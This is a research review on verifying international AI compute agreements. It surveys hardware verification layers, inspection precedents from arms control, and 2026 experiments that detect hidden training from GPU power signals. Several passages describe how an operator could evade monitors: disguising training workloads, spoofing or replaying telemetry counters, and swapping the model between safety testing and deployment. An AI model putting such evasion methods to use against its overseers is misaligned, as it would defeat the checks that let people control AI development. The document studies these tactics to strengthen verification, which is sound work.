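Baker and colleagues believe that a state could currently get around the three technical layers, and they list unsolved engineering problems for each. For chips, these include checking a finished chip against its published design and recognising code or weights that the operator has disguised. For taps, engineers still have to build suitable devices and show that the recorded traffic could only have come from the declared job. For sensors, researchers must model how fast a given job should run and how much power it should use. The sensors also need tamper-proof enclosures. Nobody has a complete test for code and data designed to fool re-execution.

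Verification would also be hard to scale, because precise measurements might require making and installing millions of sensors or taps, one for every AI chip. A single sensor for each rack would be cheaper but less precise. Design flaws in the chips are a bigger problem, because a manufacturer usually cannot repair the silicon after production. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

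They found that, as of early 2025, most of the specific problems on their list were getting little or no work. One family of devices had received $4.1 million in research grants in 2024, and funders had announced another $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms, not all of it for verification.

### Inspectors in place of missing technology

Governments might want an agreement before any of this is ready. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered how the United States and China could check on each other in that situation. They argue that physical access can often replace a missing device if both governments allow it. They apply the idea to three goals: finding out where the AI chips are, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and making sure that safety tests are run on the right model.

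The argument works best for location. In the high-technology version, a chip would exchange signed messages with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it is. This depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make a different machine answer in the chip's place. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected adequately secure new chips to take at least two years. They thought a secure processor attached to existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Inspectors could start much sooner. Operators would report their sites, inspectors would count the chips and check a random sample, and cameras would show whether anyone removed chips.

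Access also helps to rule out large training runs. Inspectors could exclude sites that lack the hardware for one, then restrict the network connections between groups of chips at the remaining sites. Training requires chips to exchange many corrections to the weights, whereas a model answering questions only receives and sends text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to the outside. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would never need to see the code. At 40% utilisation, 128 isolated H100s would take about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP. These restrictions would be less effective if researchers found ways to train with much less communication, and developers are already making progress on this.

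Inspectors are less useful for confirming which model a safety test examined. An operator could submit a harmless model for testing and run a different one. Scher and Thiergart propose using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code that both sides have approved. This could hide the model from the testers and the test questions from the operator, while showing that the tested model is the one in use. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried such confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot shows the method can work between cooperative partners, but existing chips may not be secure enough against a hostile state.

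If the verifier cannot trust the chip, both sides can guard a room that holds a trusted cluster of computers. The verifier supplies the computers and makes sure nobody alters them, while the operator controls everything that leaves the room. The operator can then bring in a secret model, and the verifier leaves with only a short answer, such as whether the model passed. Scher and Thiergart admit that it is a lot to ask for computers that both sides trust. People can guard the machines and check the cables, but they still need a computer to examine the computation.

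### Known sites, new chips and hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task according to how a chip could end up doing forbidden work. An operator might misuse a chip at a monitored site, divert a new chip before it reaches one, or use an old chip at a site that nobody has found. They call the three corresponding sub-problems preventing escape from the control regime, preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition, and detecting hidden capacity. The first covers everything that Baker and colleagues want to verify about declared clusters, while the other two split up the search for undeclared ones.

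The division is useful because the fallback differs in each case. Inspectors can have the power cut at a monitored site, and governments can halt chip production, but no one can shut down an undiscovered site.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into these sub-problems. They found 15 kinds of measure for monitored sites, 11 for new chips and eight for hidden capacity. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, and two have no measure for finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the literature concentrates on keeping known sites under control. These counts are a crude measure of attention, because they depend on how one groups the measures, and human intelligence counts as one kind however much work it involves. The two proposals with no measure for finding hidden sites are stronger evidence of a gap.

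The six-layer design has a similar weakness. Its first layer would deal with hidden clusters by making chips refuse unapproved work, but setting this up would require finding the factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with the help of informants, intelligence agencies and satellites. The taps and sensors would rely on tracking chips from the factory onwards, which is difficult for chips already in use. The design therefore has fewer independent checks where Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that governments could reliably find secret data centres, except perhaps those with more than 50,000 chips, and would put most of the effort into tracking the chips.

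Koopmanschap and Barten do not recommend moving all research to the search for hidden sites, because progress there may be harder than on the other two sub-problems. Their confidence about those two depends on governments implementing the controls successfully, and they leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### Performance against a real adversary

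The designs are meant to withstand states, and Scher and Thiergart imagine a government spending billions of dollars to defeat them. But the papers consider only attacks that the designers or their advisers thought of. Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible defence against every way they identified of cheating the six main layers. This is useful because an obvious attack without a defence would have ruled a design out, but it doesn't show how many attacks they missed or whether the defences would work once built.

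The interviews give some reason for caution, because many of the computer-security experts pointed out that verifying an AI agreement differs from the situations they usually study. Normally the user of a secure chip can trust at least the company that designed it or the cloud company that runs it. Under an AI agreement, the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user might all be working for a government that wants to cheat.

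Security hardware also has a poor record against much weaker attackers. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated hardware security module they had got hold of. Some products have improved. iPhones, for example, are much harder to break into than they were a decade ago. But Apple achieved this over many years of attacks by outsiders, and verification devices have had no comparable test.

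The 95% in the sampling example therefore describes only random selection. Calculating the real probability of detection would also require measuring how often a check recognises misuse that an operator is trying to hide. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot programmes, then having leading security experts or intelligence agencies attack the devices, and only then mass-producing them. They also suggest publishing some details of the system so that both sides can trust it, and keeping others secret so that cheats cannot prepare for them. Independent experts could not test the secret parts.

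## The record of inspections in arms control

Inspectors have visited missile factories, nuclear plants and chemical works under arms control treaties, but not yet data centres. The history of these inspections is the best evidence of what rival governments will let each other see. It is weaker evidence of how well inspectors detect cheating, because few states are known to have attempted serious cheating and the most successful attempts may still be secret.

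### The test-ban talks of 1963

In early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The gap had once been much wider. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union first proposed three in August 1960, when the United States wanted 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining of "NATO spies", and later returned to two or three. In a letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, published by The American Presidency Project, President Kennedy said that a request for eight to ten was already a large cut from the earlier 12 to 20.

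The inspectors would have travelled to the sites of suspicious tremors, because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The US government held that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests below five kilotons. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written at the time, argued that better seismology had made the demand for seven inspections look unwarranted. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that American officials also disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

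On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer altogether. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, saw no use in arguing, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. He and his British colleague said their governments would accept, without inspection, a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The resulting treaty banned tests in those three environments but not underground.

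The sensors did improve. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the six-layer design's lead author, describes the network of about 300 stations that now monitors for nuclear explosions. The network costs roughly $100 million a year and detected all six of North Korea's known tests. That record is good but short, since a network that caught only 61% of such tests would still have a one in twenty chance of catching all six. The comprehensive test ban that the network is meant to verify has still not entered into force.

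As they did with nuclear testing, governments may settle for an AI treaty that covers only what they can check from outside, such as very large data centres. However, a training run sends out no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion, which can be detected thousands of kilometres away.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. To enforce it, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*).

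Most inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and its successors relied on counting and tape measures. These weren't enough to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, because the two had the same first stage. Inspectors told the missiles apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

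The inspectors visited only declared sites, and each side used satellites and presumably spies to look for undeclared ones. Baker finds one allegation of serious secret cheating in the three American-Russian treaties with extensive inspections. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Inspectors had left the factories about 13 years earlier, so the evidence had to come from intelligence. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* that both governments had wanted inspections to end after a set period because they feared that inspectors would learn about other weapons. Baker tentatively judges American monitoring adequate, although the timing of the accusation leaves some doubt about how early the United States detected the programme.

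A similar watch on the gates of chip-packaging plants and data centres could help a verifier count AI chips. Inspectors would have to open boxes and check serial numbers, because an AI chip, unlike a missile, fits in a briefcase. They could also tolerate more mistakes, since a single missing chip would not be a serious breach, as a missing missile would be. The larger difference is that possessing a banned missile is itself the violation, whereas counting chips does not show what they compute. Evaluators stationed inside AI companies may come closer to finding that out. Baker also reports that New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, dropped permanent monitoring at factory gates because it was expensive and not very useful.

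### Checking a warhead without seeing it

An inspector who measures a nuclear warhead too closely can learn how to build one. Under New START, the host put soft covers over the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Inspectors counted the covered objects, which gave them the number of warheads without revealing their shape.

A cover could also hide a dummy. To confirm that an object is a real warhead, an inspector needs to measure its radiation, but a detailed reading would reveal what the warhead contains and in what amounts. An information barrier is meant to let the inspector learn the answer without seeing the reading. The usual procedure runs as follows:

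1. The two sides agree on a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a container holds more than a set mass of weapons-grade plutonium.
2. They jointly design a sealed box that contains a radiation detector, a very simple computer and two lamps. It has no radio and keeps no data once the power is off.
3. The host or both sides build several copies. The inspectors choose some at random to take apart at home, where they look for hidden switches, and choose another for the measurement.
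4. Both sides test that copy on one object that should pass and one that should fail.
5. The host brings in the warhead in a closed container. The box takes its reading, lights the green or the red lamp, and erases the rest.

The host worries that the box will leak the reading, and the inspector worries that the host can rig it to show green. Choosing boxes at random helps with both problems, but the box that measured the warhead normally stays with the host, so the inspectors never dismantle that one. The result also depends on which property the box tests, since a plain lump of plutonium would pass a test for mass. To rule that out, the sides can compare the object with a warhead that the inspectors picked from a deployed missile, but then the box has to store a secret reference reading. Governments have built and tested prototypes, but no treaty has yet relied on one to confirm a warhead.

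The guarded room with a trusted cluster, described earlier, is an information barrier for AI. A warhead check is simple enough to run on a crude circuit that both sides can examine part by part, but re-executing a piece of a training run takes modern AI chips with billions of transistors, which nobody can examine that way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects more broadly that treaty checks rest on physical measurements which trained experts can confirm independently, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. This is a strong objection to treaties about what a model will do, but it applies less to limits on chips and electricity, which inspectors can count and meter.

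### Nuclear accounts

The closest precedent for compute accounting is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the agency check their nuclear material. Each state lists its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of what they hold, receive and send out. Inspectors then weigh containers, take samples, read radiation detectors and check the cameras and seals they left on earlier visits.

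The International Atomic Energy Agency bases the intensity of its inspections on two goals. The first is to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of the material needed for one bomb, which Baker gives as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that fuels a bomb) in highly enriched uranium. The second is to detect the loss before the state could finish a weapon, so the agency inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive material, it aims for a 90–95% chance of detection. Critics think that a bomb could take only one-half to one-eighth of the material the agency assumes, and that modern enrichment has made the time limits too long.

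The agency combines quick checks of many containers with precise checks of a few. In a store of 1,000 cans, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium, a thief could take a significant quantity by emptying four cans. Inspectors would have to check more than half the store for a 95% chance of picking at least one of the four, but a rough measurement would be enough to recognise an empty can. If the thief instead took 40 grams from each of 200 cans, a random sample of 14 would be enough, but each measurement would have to be precise enough to detect a 2% loss. The operator of a large computing cluster could similarly divert whole racks or take a little time from every chip, so a verifier would also need both kinds of check.

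Nuclear inspections have an excellent record at declared sites. Baker finds no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. The inspections are also cheap. The International Atomic Energy Agency spent about $150 million on verification in 2022 and carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year, or roughly $50,000 each.

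Compute monitoring resembles nuclear safeguards in form. A compute threshold corresponds to the significant quantity, and the length of a forbidden run sets the time limit for detecting it. But an inspector who arrives late can still weigh plutonium, whereas chip time that went unrecorded can no longer be measured. The amount of material needed for a bomb also changes far more slowly than the amount of compute needed for a given AI capability.

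### Secret sites and the Additional Protocol

Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in the early 1990s by working at secret facilities while the agency inspected its declared ones. The inspectors had little authority to look for secret sites. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that the basic safeguards did not reveal. Several years after Israel bombed a building in Syria, the agency concluded that it had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor.

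The negotiators of the basic system knowingly left this gap. Baker reports that experts give two explanations, usually with little evidence. They say that negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and that negotiators thought most states could not build a complete set of plants in secret. Some current AI proposals make similar assumptions about spies and the difficulty of making advanced chips.

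The basic system did have successes outside its main purpose. When inspectors first examined North Korea's accounts, they found that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Detecting the discrepancy did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, because diplomacy then failed.

After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspection agreements that more than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have since adopted. It requires states to report more sites, including factories that make centrifuges, and lets inspectors visit them at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors may also take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country, because uranium work leaves particles behind. Inspectors still depend heavily on national intelligence agencies for tips about where to look.

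Baker finds that the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure but has hardly been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons under the protocol, and it denies having done so. Samples from three suspected sites there contained processed uranium. The agency also takes a long time to clear honest states. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared material or activities.

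The secret nuclear sites are the best evidence from arms control against checking only declared data centres. The Additional Protocol's most useful tool, environmental sampling, has no obvious counterpart for compute. Inspectors can use uranium dust to detect work that stopped long ago, but an empty hall that once held AI chips may show them only that someone used a lot of electricity.

### Iran after June 2025

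Iran shows how quickly a state can close an inspection system that depends on its cooperation. The IAEA lost access to the main Iranian nuclear sites when Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. Inspectors had returned to several undamaged facilities by November 2025, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. Another war began in February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that September but could reach no other facility, according to an IAEA report of 13 November 2026 described in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

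Just before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which would contain up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency has not been able to check this stock for about 17 months, although even its least frequent schedule requires a check every 12 months. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment site at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due there the next day. The attacks prevented the visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the site is.

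The agency therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material, but it has no proof of this. In September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

Some AI proposals would copy the arms control rule that an operator who shuts inspectors out is in breach. The rule worked in Iran's case to the extent that the refusal reached the Security Council, but it did not reveal where the uranium was. A state that shut inspectors out of its data centres could complete many large training runs in 17 months.

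### Chemical plants and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that private industry can tolerate international inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors, who check weapon stocks and their destruction and visit commercial plants to confirm that the plants make what their owners declare. During the negotiations, chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets, and governments largely agreed.

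One result was managed access. The convention's verification annex allows hosts to remove documents, cover equipment and log off computers. Hosts may also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, which acts as an information barrier.

Managed access would be harder to arrange for AI. During an inspection of a chemical plant, the host can switch off the computers, which hold many of the secrets, because the evidence is in the pipes. At a data centre, the computers hold both the evidence and the secrets. Managed access would still work for counting chips or inspecting cables, but not for learning what a workload does.

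The convention also gives every member the right to demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, and the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. This is one of the strongest formal powers in arms control, but no member used it in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but the organisation's investigators later found that it had since used chemical weapons again. Even then, no member demanded a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not use this right against a violator backed by a great power. Accusers may also fear that an inspection would find nothing. An AI treaty between the United States and China would involve two great powers, so its designers should not rely on a right of challenge that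 governments would be reluctant to use.

### Germs and the protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Governments spent much of the 1990s drafting a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

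War on the Rocks attributes the failure partly to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The technology made those disputes worse. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the rest of the factory may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. An inspector would therefore have learned a lot about the company and might still have been unsure what the fermenter was used for.

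Inspectors inside a data centre face the same two problems. But data centres are much easier to find than germ laboratories, because a group can grow a dangerous germ in a small laboratory but needs a much larger facility to train a leading AI model.

### What the Uppsala data add

Single cases can mislead, so researchers have also looked for patterns across treaties. In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament institute at Uppsala University, gathered about 60 people for two days to work with its database of arms control agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and published their results in June. They sorted the mechanisms by who inspects: the parties, a new organisation created by the treaty, or an existing one.

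In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an organisation inspects them 47.4% of the time. Organisations use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that transmit data, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. The database's ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar means of monitoring, and its seven bans on concealment, all come from two-party treaties.

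The numbers behind these percentages are small. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used the same 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements. They report that 58 of the 61 two-party mechanisms rely on mutual inspection. The other 38 mechanisms come from larger treaties, so the tenfold difference between organisations' roles in the two kinds of treaty is 18 of 38 (47.4%) against three of 61. The ratio for remote monitoring may rest on even fewer mechanisms, since seven of the 21 run by organisations and three of the other 78 would produce it. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent, because one treaty can supply several and many come from the relationship between Washington and Moscow.

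A larger problem is that the database contains only concluded agreements. It omits the talks on a comprehensive test ban in 1963 and a biological weapons protocol in 2001, which both failed partly over inspection. The data can show how successful negotiators arranged inspections, but not whether the same arrangements would have saved the talks that failed. Many agreements also lack checks. In a separate analysis of 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that 40% of all regulated weapons have no oversight.

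In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), another team from the same event, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, scored highest at 58.7, and the INF Treaty scored 53.7. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions, which the team thinks political conditions explain better than danger does. The strongest systems came from rivals with equal reason and ability to demand them. The scores cover only what the treaties provide for, and they measure it roughly. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scores 18.8, higher than the 17.4 for the Antarctic Treaty, which lets members inspect each other's stations at any time.

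From this record, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international body for AI with three layers:

- A monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with measurements that operators volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit sites when the network found an anomaly or a member asked, and would visit the largest sites routinely.
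- Certain anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another.

The automatic trigger is the most original part, because it addresses the reason challenge inspections go unused. It would need a very low false-alarm rate. If the network monitored 1,000 sites and each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on any day, it would order about 365 needless inspections a year, while the American-Russian missile treaties allowed between 10 and 28. An automatic order would also not make a country admit inspectors, as Iran shows.

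The Uppsala teams draw different conclusions about what to do first. Chennery and colleagues would have individual governments oversee AI laboratories first, then build towards an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think arrangements between two states will not be enough, and want a purpose-built organisation.

### Missiles or fermenters

Vaynman and Volpe offer a way to test how far these precedents apply to compute. They ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, a verifier has to see more. If the technology is deeply built in, each inspection reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty. They expect arms control to fail in what they call the "dead zone", where both problems are severe. Andrew Coe and Vaynman use the same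 tension between checking and spying to explain why arms control is rare.

They tested this on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some changed over time. The table shows six of them.

| Technology | Military use easy to tell apart? | Built into armed forces / economy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1970–2020 | Yes | Low / low | Agreements with various checks |
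| Warships and other vessels, 1869–2020 | Yes | High / high | Agreements checked by intelligence |
| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | No | Low / low | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical, 1850–2020 | No | Low / high | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Biological, 1953–2020 | No | Low / high | Agreement without verification |
| Space, 1970–2020 | No | High / high | Talks but no agreement |

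Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 of the 29 episodes, but they judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. Chemical and biological technology have the same ratings in the table, so the two variables alone cannot explain why only chemical technology has an inspectorate. Vaynman and Volpe claim only moderate support from the biological case.

They expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges" because military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, an inspector would need to see their inner workings, and both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. However, this prediction is about limiting military AI systems. A compute threshold applies to every large training run whatever its purpose, so the verifier only has to tell large training runs from other jobs the same chips could be doing, not a military model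 from a medical one. That is still difficult, but states have reached agreements on nuclear and chemical technology by narrowing the question in this way.

The history of rockets suggests that a treaty can need less inspection when military and civilian equipment are easy to tell apart. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the United States insisted on inspecting both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. An AI treaty might deliberately create a similar difference between the hardware used to train models and the hardware used to run them.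 If operators had to run finished models on small groups of chips with slow outside connections, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, an inspector could recognise a cluster wired for large training runs without seeing any code.

It would be harder to change how widely governments and companies use the chips. In the 1980s, the United States judged that it could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons only through inspections that would put other military and civilian space secrets at risk. War on the Rocks describes a similar danger in monitoring compute. A monitor could learn how fast a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals much less about a country's armed forces.

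Finding a compute site is therefore like verifying missiles, while determining what happens inside is like verifying biotechnology. No treaty covers a close equivalent of compute. Vaynman and Volpe exclude components such as microprocessors from their study and note that no international agreement limits the kinds of technology they excluded. They add that states had little to gain from limiting most of these technologies, so the absence of treaties does not prove that such limits are impossible.

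### Pay and the pace of change

Practical differences would remain even if governments settled the questions of access. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical agency also loses experienced people because it limits their service to seven years. Money could solve much of this. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, a third of what the nuclear agency spent on verification in 2022, but paying them $3 million each would cost twice what the agency spent. Higher pay would not remove the conflict of interest for an inspector who hopes to work for the companies later.

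The pace of change in AI may be harder to manage. Chemical inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997, because chemical weapons have changed little. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. Arms control inspections have usually improved more slowly than that. The nuclear agency began with research reactors and later covered all declared nuclear facilities. It gained wider powers to look for secret ones only after Iraq's hidden nuclear work was discovered, and the first Additional Protocols took effect in the late 1990s. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones in this way. He recommends that governments set up a limited system for AI early, with legal powers that let them close its gaps quickly when they want to.

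## Experiments that recognise training from electrical power

Power use is one of the few traces of a computation that an outsider can measure directly. Baker and colleagues included power sensors in their six-layer design, but left open how well the sensors would work against an operator trying to hide training. Four studies from 2026 tested this, and a related paper calculated how much hidden computing a power meter could miss.

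### Why training leaves a trace

Training repeats a cycle: a forward pass to make predictions, a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change, and an update that applies the changes. Inference needs only the forward pass. During the update, the chip probably spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, so it briefly draws less power before the next cycle begins.

Large clusters add a second pattern. Each chip works on its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange results and wait for the slowest. Their power use falls together while they wait. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, a large cluster may shed 80–95% of its load within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of grid stability, models a milder version in which the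 chips compute for 55–80% of a cycle lasting about a second, and power drops by roughly 30% for the rest. The size of the drop matters because a smaller one is harder to detect.

Other workloads have different power patterns from training when measured from outside the site. An ordinary cloud data centre runs millions of small jobs that start at different times, so its total power changes over minutes or hours. Inference servers add and drop customers' requests at every step, which blurs any steady rhythm in their power use. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) points to a trend of operators filling large sites with many near-identical jobs that produce the same waveform, which could make the training pattern more common.

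A chip that trains alone doesn't wait for other chips, so its power varies much less during each training cycle than when chips train together. On one Nvidia A100, the cycle changed the power by only a few watts out of about 370. Experiments on single chips therefore rely on finer details of the power signal than a meter for a whole building would record.

### Measuring from inside and outside the chip

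Nvidia's chips have built-in counters for power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities, and reading them does not slow the work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They then fitted a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, to classify whether a stretch of readings came from training.

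The program classified 98.2% of half-minute stretches correctly and raised a false alarm on 3.06% of those without training. Accuracy stayed above 99% when Rahman and Tajdari left one type of chip out of the fitting and tested the program on it. The program needed the pattern over time. In a separate test of 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, 35% had the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training, so a program using only a snapshot would have confused them with training.

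The counters reveal nothing about a model's weights or data, which could make them acceptable to companies. However, the operator controls the software that reads them, so a dishonest operator could report invented values or replay old ones. The results therefore apply to a customer who rents chips from an honest cloud company. They would apply to a hostile operator only if its chips had tamper-resistant counters, which do not yet exist.

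In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by measuring from outside. They clamped a coil around the power cables of one H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computation. When tested on models left out of the fitting, their random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Labelling every recording as training would have scored 55%. Cheaper equipment might do almost as well, since sampling 256 times more slowly reduced accuracy only to about 95%.

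A verifier using an outside probe needs access to the machines, must protect the probe from tampering and would probably have to monitor it continuously. If each probe covered one chip, as in this experiment, the 100,000-chip cluster from earlier sections would need 100,000 probes.

### What disguise costs the operator

Both teams then tried to make training look like permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round, they invented disguises to evade the current detector, then refitted it with the new examples. Several disguises worked very well at first, and a few reduced detection to below 10%. Once the detector had been refitted with examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

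A real verifier will not have examples of every trick, so it is more useful to test the detector on a family of tricks left out of its fitting. Average detection in these tests was about 92%, but in the hardest case, against an attacker who had studied how an earlier version of the detector worked, it was 42.6%. This supports Baker and colleagues' advice to keep some details of a verification system secret.

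Some disguises also left evidence that the chip's counters missed. Rahman and Tajdari also used a smart plug to measure the power drawn by a desktop computer during 49 workloads. The computer normally drew 68–80 watts more than the chip reported, but with certain disguises the gap grew to 180–230 watts. Measuring power at the outlet might therefore still expose an operator who fooled the counters.

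Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. For three of these kinds, their detector caught at least 99% of the recordings, even when they fitted it without recordings of that kind. It caught only 48–88% for the fourth. They then added a rule designed for this disguise, which raised detection to at least 98% but caused some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to set it.

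The disguises also slowed training by 28–69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report speeds, so an operator would need 39–226% more chip time to process the same amount of training data. A longer run gives the verifier more chances to notice it and uses chips that the operator could have put to other work. But the figures cover only the disguises that the two researchers tried, and a state might find ones that slow training less.

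### A detector that knows only the permitted work

A detector fitted to examples of training may also fail on kinds of ordinary work that were not in its examples. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and ran them on new recordings from the same model of chip. One detector labelled as training every recording of a language model reading prompts. The other made this mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed the hidden training run that was hardest to detect. A verifier could not have predicted from the detectors themselves which failure to expect.

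Kimpson therefore tested an approach that Scher and Thiergart had suggested. The verifier records only the work that the operator has declared and treats anything unlike it as suspicious, so it needs no examples of cheating. In this test, the declared work was a language model generating answers, the same model reading prompts, and the chip sitting idle. A program built a statistical picture of this work from one set of recordings and used a second set to decide how unusual a five-second stretch had to be to count as suspicious. Three suspicious stretches out of five triggered an alarm.

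The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training among periods of inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor found all of them. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, and in the others the median delay was 3.0 seconds. All 188 episodes used the same kind of disguise, but shorter tests with other kinds gave similar detection rates.

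The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarm during those 28 minutes of inference, though a test that short cannot rule out a true rate of about six false alarms per hour of inference.

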